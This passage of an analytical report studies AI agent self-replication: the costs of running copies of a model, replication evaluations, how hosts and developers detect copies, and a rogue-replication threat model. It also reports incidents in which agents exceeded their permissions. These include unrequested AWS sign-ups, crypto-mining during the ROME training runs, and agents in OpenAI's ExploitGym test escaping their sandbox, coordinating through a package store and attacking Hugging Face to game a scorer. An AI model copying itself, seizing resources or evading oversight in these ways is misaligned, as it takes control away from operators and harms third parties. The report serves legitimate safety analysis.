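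A complete copy also includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Such a copy runs the model on its own GPUs, so no developer can switch it off by revoking an API key. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT-6 Astra would have to steal the weights to make one, because the developers keep them on their own servers and send out only the model's replies.

An agent that uses an open-weight model can download the weights without access to the files on its current machine, because the developer has published them. For example, anyone has been able to download Mistral Large 4 since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

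An agent built on a closed model could also switch to an open one. *Persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, tested something similar with a persona from online communities. The experimenters first fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) to adopt the persona reliably. The persona then directed its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o and to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The write-up reports that the original had trouble telling the new version from itself. But an agent that moved to Llama would be only as good at running a server as Llama is, even if its personality stayed similar.

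### How much memory a large model needs

Mistral describes Mistral Large 4 as a model with 1 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights. The calculation below assumes 1.05 trillion parameters, to allow for rounding, and GPUs with 80 GB of memory, the size NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists for its H100 and A100.

```
One byte per parameter
  1.05 trillion × 1 byte     = 1,050 GB
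  1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB           = 13.1, so at least 14 GPUs

Four bits (half a byte) per parameter
  1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes  = 525 GB
  525 GB ÷ 80 GB             = 6.6, so at least 7 GPUs
```

Providers usually rent these GPUs in servers of eight, so the one-byte version needs two servers with a fast connection between them, while the four-bit version fits on one.

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion parameters at each step. It has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always active. This saves computation but not much memory, because the choice of experts changes from step to step and a fast system needs to keep all of them in memory.

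The real four-bit file is also bigger than the calculation suggests, at about 610 GB (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*), probably because formats of this kind often store some parts of a model more precisely. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total, which would leave only about 30 GB for the text the model is working on. Mistral instead recommends four B200 or B300 GPUs, which are newer and each have more than twice as much memory. The eight-GPU H100 server is therefore close to the theoretical minimum and might not work well for an agent with long tasks.

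Stronger compression reduces the memory requirement further. Lautier reports that Unsloth has produced versions at roughly two bits per parameter, which take up 302 to 378 GB and would fit in an Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. Nobody has published measurements of how much quality these versions lose. If the loss is small, a copy could run in someone's home, where no cloud provider could suspend it.

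Transferring 610 GB of weights takes about 81 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than five days at 10 megabits per second, a slow home upload speed. OpenClaw's 50 kilobytes take a fraction of a second at either speed.

### What the hardware costs

GPU rental prices vary a lot depending on the seller and how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October, one from an index of transactions and one from advertised prices. The prices for newer GPUs come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), published on 28 November. The last column is the hourly price times the number of GPUs times 730, the number of hours in an average month.

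| Hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, transaction price | $2.74 | $16,002 |
| Eight H100s, median advertised price | $3.53 | $20,615 |
| Four B200s | $9.52 | $27,798 |
| Four B300s | $10.85 | $31,682 |

Large buyers can negotiate, but an unknown customer renting one server would probably pay close to the advertised price. IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU prices* found that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure charged $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour in September 2026, compared with $1.99 to $6.79 at smaller companies and marketplaces. Even at $6.88 an hour each, eight GPUs cost about $40,000 a month.

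GPU rental prices also rose during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that prices have risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. Akash Network, a computing marketplace, reported a median price of $6.22 for the B200 in August, about a third below the November figure, though the two sources may measure prices differently. Sometimes it is hard to find any GPUs to rent, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described in April.

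Paying for access to a model that someone else runs is much cheaper. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. An agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million each day would pay $9.10 a day, or about $277 a month. A $5 server for its scaffold brings the monthly total to $282. Running the same agent on eight rented H100s would cost more than 50 times as much, and the main benefit would be independence from Mistral.

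A smaller model narrows the gap. One with 14 billion parameters fits easily on a single H100, which costs about $2,000 a month at the transaction price, and could also run on much cheaper hardware. But a small model is usually worse at the work it would need to do to keep itself running.

### Whether an agent can earn its keep

An agent that supports itself has to meet a simple condition over time:

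```
income > GPU rent or model fees + server + storage and traffic
         + any other services it uses
```

The GPU rent alone for the eight H100s is $21.92 an hour, day and night. A person working 160 hours a month would have to charge $100 an hour to cover it. The agent that costs $282 a month would need to earn only 39 cents an hour if it worked around the clock.

Several agents can share one set of weights, because a GPU server can handle many requests at once. If ten agents shared the eight H100s, each would have to earn about $1,600 a month, but the 30 GB of spare memory might not be enough for ten long tasks. All ten would also stop if the host shut down the server.

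There is little good evidence on whether agents can earn this much. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes experiments with prediction markets, freelance work, new cryptocurrency tokens and job applications. The essay says many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but warns that hype is hard to separate from fact, since one of the products for sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw. It gives no accounts showing whether an agent covered its costs for several months.

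The essay predicts that agents will compete well on tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a person. This is plausible for an agent with costs of $282 a month, but it would also compete with other agents. A company can run the same model at the same price, and also has a bank account, a reputation and someone to deal with complaints. Competition between such companies would push the price of the work down towards the cost of running the model, leaving little profit for an agent with no legal identity.

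An agent running Mistral Large 4 could also sell spare GPU time, but not legally. The model's licence requires a separate agreement with Mistral before anyone offers the model to others as a service, and an agent acting on nobody's behalf can't sign one. It could ignore the licence, or it could run scams, which the essay lists as one way agents might raise money. Illegal income would help cover the agent's costs but would also give victims and banks a reason to look for it.

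An agent may not need to earn anything if a person pays for it. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions the Automaton project, whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents. A supporter could keep one scaffold copy running indefinitely for $282 a month.

### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

The first detailed tests date from 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, worked at the Alignment Research Center, in a team that later became the independent research organisation METR. By their definition, an agent capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" can do four things without help:

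- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online
- turn that income, or other assets, into more computing power
- set up its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

The definition does not require an agent to steal its weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted it to cover cases where someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

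Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, on 12 tasks that they considered easier than real replication. In one task, the agent received an AWS account and had to set up GPT-J, an early open model, on a rented server. In another, it had to write a script that would restart it whenever its machine rebooted. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files. They often made sensible plans but failed when something went wrong. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but warned that the tests could not rule out replication by the next generation.

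Less than two years later, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had made complete copies of themselves, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The researchers connected each of 32 open-weight models to their own scaffold and told each system to replicate itself. Each system had to log in to a service modelled on Google Cloud, request a machine, transfer its weights and scaffold, install missing software, and start both the model and the agent program.

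Eleven of the 32 systems that Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, which used Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded seven times. A system using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general test of ability, tended to succeed more often (the correlation was 0.69). Pan and colleagues mostly chose open-weight models because a copy of an agent that uses a closed model would still depend on the developer's server.

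The test left out most of the difficulties of real replication. The old and new machines were containers (isolated environments) on the same physical server. The researchers supplied the login details and a GPU, and nobody had to pay for anything. The agent's files included scripts for starting the model, although the researchers had left some necessary packages off the installation list. A trial counted as a success if the model and the agent program were running on the new machine and the copy answered a greeting. The researchers then deleted both containers, so the study doesn't show whether a copy could keep running for a day.

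Pan and colleagues argue that earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed to bring out what models could do. They may be right that a better scaffold helps, but their results don't directly contradict the companies' results, because the tests were different. OpenAI's tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and both companies asked agents to install a separate model rather than their own.

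The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers a longer period. It uses 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, the institute's replication benchmark. The tasks cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a machine and keeping access to that machine. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled with copying themselves and keeping access.

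A score of 60% on separate tasks does not mean a model would complete 60% of real replication attempts. An agent that had to get through four stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). It might do better if it could retry failed stages, or worse if the real stages were harder than the tests. The institute describes its tasks as simplified. It considers models released up to October 2025 unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but much stronger ones have appeared since.

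In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that agents could break into other computers and start working copies of a model there. But Palisade had told the agents to replicate (The Decoder, *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*) and had made the target systems vulnerable on purpose (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

These tests mostly measure whether an agent can replicate when told to, not whether it would try unprompted. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on something else learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without an explicit instruction, in a scenario they had built to see whether it could. Nine months later, the UK AI Security Institute said there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

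### What a copy has to do for weeks

A copy that answers a greeting has passed the tests, but it still has to deal with ordinary server problems. If the machine restarts, the agent program has to start again by itself. Log files slowly fill the disk. The software needs security updates, especially since the server probably holds a wallet or a key worth stealing. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that people found many ways to hack OpenClaw and that its developers were fixing the flaws quickly. A copy would remain exposed until it installed those fixes, and it would sometimes have to repair what an update broke.

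A scaffold copy also has to cope with developers retiring old models. Once its model is retired, requests for that model fail even if the key still works and the bill is paid. The copy would have to switch to a newer model beforehand, or have a script do so, because it can't work out a fix once its model is gone.

The agent also has to keep notes on which bills are due, which accounts it uses and what it has promised customers, because its history soon becomes longer than the model's context window. An error in these notes can cause problems weeks later.

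Small daily risks add up over time. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake:

```
chance of lasting 30 days = 0.99^30 = 74%
chance of lasting 90 days = 0.99^90 = 40%
```

No published test measures the real daily figure. The best agent in InfraBench, described earlier, got a perfect result in 78% of its attempts, but those tasks were harder than a normal day of looking after one server, and most of the imperfect results would not have been fatal.

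Much of the routine work also needs no intelligence, because a competent engineer or agent can set up automatic updates, log deletion and restarts once, and ordinary software then carries them out. The agent's judgement matters mainly for unusual events, such as a failed payment or an email from the host. A server with few such events might run for months with little attention, as many forgotten servers do.

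A second copy with another host would help too. If each copy could restart the other within a day, the agent would stop running only if both failed at about the same time. With a 1% daily risk for each, that would happen on roughly one day in 10,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, but they often wouldn't be if the copies shared a model, notes and a source of money. A bad update or an empty wallet could stop both on the same day. The added cost of a second copy is small for a $5 server but large for eight GPUs.

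*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests testing this directly by seeing whether an agent can set up and fund a hosting account and then keep itself running there for, say, a week. We would learn more about upkeep from this than from another test that ends with a greeting.

### How providers find and stop a copy

Hosting companies usually notice an abusive account by its effects. When a server sends spam or scans other networks, the people affected can look up which host owns its internet address and complain. The host then checks which customer was using it. Hosts also monitor traffic and payments. A new account that runs every processor at full power within an hour may be mining cryptocurrency with a stolen card. A disputed charge is another warning sign.

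The host may give the customer a deadline to explain or fix the problem, or cut the server off immediately if the harm is serious. An agent that manages its own account has to read these requests and reply convincingly. It may also have to prove its identity, even if it avoided the checks at sign-up. If it doesn't answer, the host can suspend the whole account, which stops every machine in it.

A copy that does nothing conspicuous is harder to find. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that a scaffold on a small server looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The essay recommends that hosts look for servers that frequently call model developers' APIs and check those for dangerous behaviour. Many ordinary businesses run such servers, so flagging servers by this pattern alone would produce many false alarms. The essay also predicts that it will be hard to tell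 acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

Model developers are better placed to detect a copy because they receive the text of each request. A request in which an agent discusses how to pay for its own server is much stronger evidence than traffic volume. Developers can also stop many copies at once, since revoking a key cuts off every scaffold that uses it. The table compares this with other ways to stop a copy.

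| Action | Effect on a scaffold copy | Effect on a copy with its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer revokes its model key | Can't act unless it has another key | None |
| The host suspends its account | Stops, but a replacement server is cheap | Stops, and needs new GPUs and a fresh download of the weights |
| A bank or exchange blocks its money | Stops when a bill goes unpaid | Stops when a bill goes unpaid, probably sooner because its costs are higher |
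| Someone revokes its cloud credential | Keeps running but can't rent more machines with that credential | The same |

None of these actions is certain to be permanent. A scaffold copy could move to a different developer's model, and *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that an agent might split up its requests to make their purpose less obvious. As open-weight models improve, a copy can more easily avoid developers by running a model itself. It then needs GPUs, which few hosts offer without a substantial payment, and a bill of $16,000 a month is more conspicuous than one for $5. Even so, a host might see nothing unusual about a customer who pays on time and uses GPUs to run a language model, as many start-ups do.

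A network of machines with no central owner would be even harder to shut down. Moltbunker is a project that claims to let agents run and copy themselves on such a network. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes it as probably a cryptocurrency scam, but says a working equivalent could appear within about a year.

The essay also compares these agents to computer viruses, which can return after a successful shutdown. In 2021 police and other agencies from eight countries seized servers belonging to Emotet, a large criminal malware network, and made arrests. Emotet was spreading again within a year. However, Emotet had people who could rebuild it, and an agent acting for nobody would not have that help.

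## Cases in which agents used computing resources without authorization

In the replication tests, researchers told agents to copy themselves and usually gave them somewhere to do it. Several accounts from 2025 and 2026 instead describe agents that used computing resources nobody had offered them. Each agent was working for a person or company, and the accounts differ mainly in how far the agent went beyond what that person or company had permitted.

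### Christian Posta's AWS services

Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, according to *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026). Posta wasn't sure what else it had done.

This is one person's account, which Smith retells in an article about a Solo.io product that monitors agents on employees' laptops. The company presents the incident as one of three that led it to build the product, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the story. Smith covers the incident in a few sentences and doesn't name the services, say what they cost or explain how it ended.

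"Signed up" could mean that the agent switched on new services in an AWS account Posta already had, or that it opened a new account. In the first case, the agent could have used a key on his computer and needed only a command or two, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it came across. The second would be more surprising, because the agent would have had to get through the phone code and the card check. I think the first is more likely, given Posta's job. In either case, he had authorized the agent to make a repair but not to buy anything.

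### Cryptocurrency mining on ROME's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a language model built for use in agents and trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn a reward. During this stage, the model practised completing set tasks by running code in sandboxes.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code.

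The researchers concluded that the agent had diverted some of the training GPUs to mining. In another instance, it had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks did not require them. The researchers had authorized the agent to use the hardware for its training tasks, so it rented nothing new, but the mining took computing power from training and raised the project's costs.

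The matching timestamps make an outside intruder less likely, but they don't show whether the agent chose to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that installs public software can unknowingly start a hidden mining program, and the paper doesn't address that possibility. It also doesn't give the amount mined, how long the mining lasted or who would have received the coins. The recipient matters because an agent that controlled the wallet would have begun to earn an income.

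The researchers responded by building training examples in which the agent meets a similar opportunity and acts safely. They don't report when the mining stopped or whether the new training prevented it from happening again.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began in July 2026 with OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It allowed the agents to attack their assigned targets and install software from an internal package store. It intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

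Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. From 8 July, some agents got past the network controls through flaws in the package store. They also used the store to leave messages for each other.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three researchers found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

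The agents relied mainly on three outside systems:

| System | What the agents used it for | What gave them access |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Running code, reading private data, storing files, passing commands | Credentials that users had exposed online, and security flaws |
| A container that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud provider | A base for the attack and a route to the internet | A flaw in an application that required no login |
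| A user's account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Storing files and stolen credentials | A credential that was already public |

None of the owners had agreed to this. Modal says the agents compromised only the customer's container, not Modal's own platform, so any charge for the extra use would have gone to that customer.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines and gained administrator-level access to one cluster. They also started pods in two connected clusters. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, manages as a unit. Starting a pod is a form of provisioning, but it uses machines that the cluster's owner already pays for, so the agents did not need a payment card or have to pass an identity check.

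In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days, counting only the actions the company could recover.

The accounts differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI and Hugging Face say the agents tried to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read many of the agents' written reasoning steps, think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents wanted other people's machines because the machines would help with the test. Neither account contains any sign that the agents were trying to set themselves up independently of OpenAI.

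### What kept running after the agents moved on

The agents left a small control program on Hugging Face's machines. It checked for new commands every few seconds, ran them and sent back the results. The program contained no model, so it could do nothing new unless an agent at OpenAI sent it a command. This made the attack easier to stop than a complete copy of an agent would have been.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

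Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also contacted Modal, which closed off the customer's container. Hugging Face knew by then that the attacker was an AI agent system, but did not know whose it was.

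OpenAI worked that out on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. This was a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack and twelve days after the agents first reached the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed several warning signs. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

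Stopping the agents also did not remove everything they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys and code from the earlier activity in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any earlier program to still be running. A provider that suspends an agent's servers but overlooks a saved key could have the same problem.

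During the cleanup, OpenAI shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Resources created in OpenAI's own cloud

The activity on 19 July also included the clearest example of agents provisioning cloud resources without permission. Agents in OpenAI's research environment took control of a cluster and obtained credentials for the company's cloud services. They used these credentials to create public load balancers, which could have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. OpenAI says this was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but doesn't explain why the agents created the load balancers.

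The requests used OpenAI's credentials, so the bill would have gone to OpenAI. The company later blocked that environment from creating internet-facing load balancers.

In an earlier episode, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research project found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. One agent used a credential to set up a small web proxy, a program that passes on internet traffic, on Hugging Face's hosting service, in effect deploying a server program under a stranger's name. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

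### Which kinds of case have occurred

The cases fall into four groups according to whose resources the agents used and how they got them.

| Kind of use | Documented examples | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| New resources created or bought with the operator's credential | OpenAI's load balancers; probably Posta's AWS services | Good for OpenAI; one person's account for Posta |
| The operator's existing hardware put to another use | Mining during ROME's training | The developers' own short account |
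| Resources taken from someone else | Hugging Face, the Modal customer, the Organization 1 user, the May proxy | Good; several organisations examined the July attack |
| An account with a provider that the agent opened for itself | None | Agents tried during the July attack, apparently without success |

The DN42 case resembles the cases in the first group, but the operator had given the agent an AWS key and approved the project, so the dispute was mostly about scale.

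On 10 July, several agents tried to register accounts with Hugging Face, and the site rejected some as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had observed no successful registrations. The 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI later removed don't count as accounts with an outside provider, because they existed only inside the company's own package store.

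I don't think the empty group is strong evidence that sign-up checks work. By the time the agents tried to register, one of them had found working credentials for other people's accounts, which had a history and permission to upload files. An agent that can find someone else's credentials has less reason to keep trying to register. The Hugging Face attempts also provide little evidence about cloud providers that ask for a card and a phone number, since the agents were trying to join a site for sharing models and data.

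Each of these agents was also acting for an operator that ran the model and paid for it.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports usually don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong. The investigators of the July attack do give some totals, but the share of agents that took part depends heavily on which total one uses. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means 20,000 or more, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. However, of 533 agents that were already active on the message board around the start of the attack, more than 90% joined in.

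Neither figure shows how often agents misuse computing resources in ordinary work, because these agents had reduced safeguards, very large budgets and, in many cases, impossible tasks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents on the same test were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the incident, and had an interest in the result.

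The 700 agents' decisions were also not independent. The agents shared credentials, gave each other assignments and saw that others were already taking part, so for estimating a rate, the attack is closer to one event than to hundreds.

People also hear mainly about conspicuous cases. ROME's activity triggered a firewall alert, and the Hugging Face agents took thousands of actions on a company's production systems. An agent that leaves one unneeded server running in a large company's account might add only a few dollars to a bill that nobody reads line by line. If someone does notice, they may delete the server and tell no one. We therefore can't tell from published incidents how common such cases are.

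OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues examined and agreed with them on seven questions. This scope excluded the load balancers, the company's response and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though it was one of the two models under investigation. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified as an experiment. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

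A complete record of events would not explain why a model behaved as it did. According to The Decoder, METR says this requires tracing the behaviour back through the model's training and checking whether the planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI has begun this work by reviewing past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their assigned tasks over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model. Such a review can measure how often a behaviour occurs because it includes the runs in which nothing happened. Measuring how often customers' agents create servers nobody asked for would require a similar review of logs from ordinary cloud accounts.

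## What provisioning adds to the risk of losing control

Each agent in those incidents relied on a model that its operator could switch off, and the July attack on Hugging Face faded once most of the agents behind it stopped. The loss of control would be more serious if an agent kept acting after its operator had shut it down. An agent could do this by obtaining its own computing power, but only if several other things also went wrong.

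### The argument in steps

1. An agent pursues a goal that its operator did not set and would not accept.
2. It obtains computing power that the operator can't switch off.
3. It starts a working copy of itself there, with access to a model.
4. The copy pays its bills and avoids anyone who would shut it down.
5. The operator switches off the original, and the copy carries on.
6. The copies become numerous or capable enough to do serious harm before people can stop them all.

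| Step | What it mainly depends on | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted goal | Motive | Training and monitoring |
| Computing power | Provisioning, with money or a stolen credential | Permissions, quotas, identity checks |
| Working copy | Weights, or a key to a model that someone else runs | Guarding the weights, revoking the key |
| Survival after the original stops | Money, upkeep and concealment | Unpaid bills, complaints, investigations |
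| Serious harm | Scale, and other abilities such as hacking | The defences of whatever the copies attack |

Provisioning adds to the risk of losing control only if the agent gets computing power that its operator can't shut down. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier policy example copies itself to a t2.micro in its company's test account. The company can delete that copy with one command. If the agent uses a stolen key to start the copy in a stranger's account, the company can't delete it, but the stranger and AWS can. If the agent rents a server anonymously with cryptocurrency, the host may be the only one who can switch it off.

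*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that the ability to acquire cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from the ability to acquire resources, because people can easily exchange it for goods and services. This is nearly true of a $5 server, but less true of a large GPU cluster, whose sellers usually want to know who the buyer is.

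An agent can also get computing power without renting it, as the agents at Hugging Face did by starting pods on machines they had broken into. Controls on renting therefore only partly block this step. The calculation below uses invented figures and treats renting and breaking in as independent:

```
chance of getting computing power = 1 − (1 − rent) × (1 − break in)

renting is easy:  1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.30) = 93%
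renting is hard:  1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.30) = 36%
```

Making renting ten times harder reduces the agent's chance of succeeding at this step by a factor of only 2.6. An agent that already has a 93% chance would gain little from better cloud skills, because even certain success would raise the overall risk by less than 8% if the other steps stayed the same. The risk from such an agent depends more on its motive, its access to weights and its ability to hide.

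### Why an agent might want more computing power

An agent can have a motive to acquire more computing power even if it doesn't value its own survival, because computing power helps with many tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this motive to training, which rewards models for solving problems aggressively or for convincing people that they have solved them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

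An agent that takes extra GPUs to pass a test has little reason to keep them once the test is over. A task with no natural end, such as making money or keeping a service online, could give an agent a reason to keep them. Evidence from short tasks may therefore understate the risk from agents that run for months.

A person can also supply the motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Such an agent might be doing what its creator wanted, and better training against unwanted goals would not help if the creator could undo that training.

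### METR's rogue replication model

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR asked whether agents that no human controlled could support themselves and multiply.

METR considered business email compromise as a way for agents to earn income. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to pay the wrong account. METR estimated that agents capturing 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the October 2026 transaction price given earlier, each $100 million would rent about 520 eight-H100 servers for a year.

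METR suggested that agents could get hardware by using shell companies to pass basic identity checks, or by buying gaming graphics cards from retailers. The agents would need people to collect and install the cards, but could hire them online under a pretext. They could then spread the hardware over many small sites. METR consulted specialists and concluded that competent use of known anonymity methods would probably keep most of these sites hidden.

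METR therefore saw no single obstacle that was sure to stop agents from reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers. Agents could still be likely to fail, because they would have to get past every obstacle.

The authors disagreed about how likely agents were to reach a large scale. METR said it was not prioritising this threat, though it still wanted to test some of the abilities involved because they could make other risks worse. There is a good case for that choice, because hosting companies, banks and police get repeated chances to interrupt agents outside an AI company, while an agent inside one could do damage in fewer steps. METR's later work has looked closely at that second possibility.

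### Whether a rogue population could grow

A rogue copy depends on a host, and often on a model developer, that can cut it off. But no single off switch would stop all the copies, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) overstates the problem when it claims that measures such as monitoring API calls and shutting down servers become ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably, because a host that finds a copy can still switch it off.

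The number of copies would then depend on how fast they multiplied and how quickly people found them, much as with an infectious disease:

```
R = new copies each copy starts per day × average days before shutdown

R above 1: the population grows
R below 1: the population shrinks
```

Suppose a scaffold copy costs $282 a month, as in the earlier example, and earns $400. It saves $118 a month, so it needs about 73 days to save enough to run another copy for its first month. If hosts and developers shut copies down after 60 days on average, R is about 0.8 and the population dies out, but if they take 90 days, the population grows. Providers can therefore contain such a population without catching every copy, as long as profits are small. An agent that made large sums from fraud could replace its copies much faster.

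The concentration of advanced GPUs in a few companies is a stronger obstacle to training a new model than to running an existing one. A model too large for one server can be split across several, with each server running some of the layers and passing its results on. Suppose a very large model passes on 32,768 numbers per token, at one byte each:

```
ordinary data-centre link, 1 gigabyte a second
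   1,000,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 30,500 tokens a second

slow home upload, 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) a second
   1,250,000 ÷ 32,768     ≈ 38 tokens a second
```

The agent in the earlier cost example reads 10 million tokens a day, or about 116 a second. The data-centre link could carry this easily, although each extra server adds some delay. The slow home connection could carry only about a third of it, unless the agent avoided reprocessing earlier text. Scattered gaming computers would therefore be a much poorer substitute for rented servers than their number suggests.

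Governments could make GPUs harder to rent, but some countries might keep looser rules to attract business. METR's argument applies even if rogue agents control only a tiny fraction of the world's GPUs, since a few hundred servers could be hard to eliminate completely.

Those agents would also face competitors that have more hardware and can legally use the best models. Security teams could use the same models to look for the agents. Criminals could use the models to run the same frauds, which would leave less money for agents working alone. If the agents committed more fraud, more victims would help investigators trace them.

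The usual reply is that the agents don't have to win this competition to survive. Criminal hacking networks have lasted for years against opponents with far more resources, partly because their members work in small groups, so one arrest doesn't expose everyone. Rogue agents could also work in small groups, but copies of one model might make the same mistakes, which would help investigators find several groups at once.

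A rogue AI's survival alone would not be a catastrophe. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a powerful rogue AI could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state. That argument depends on the AI combining cloud provisioning with abilities such as persuasion and cyberattack, and doing so at scale. A few copies that can barely pay for their servers would be closer to a persistent criminal nuisance. They could become more dangerous if they switched to better open-weight models as these were released, and they would make any international pause in AI development harder to enforce.

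### Computing power inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company already has access to much of what a rogue agent outside would have to find.

| | Inside an AI company | On rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | The company already has them | The agent has to rent them |
| Weights | On the company's machines | The agent has to steal them or use an open-weight model |
| Payment and identity checks | None | Often both |
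| Who can switch it off | The company | Each host, for its own machines |
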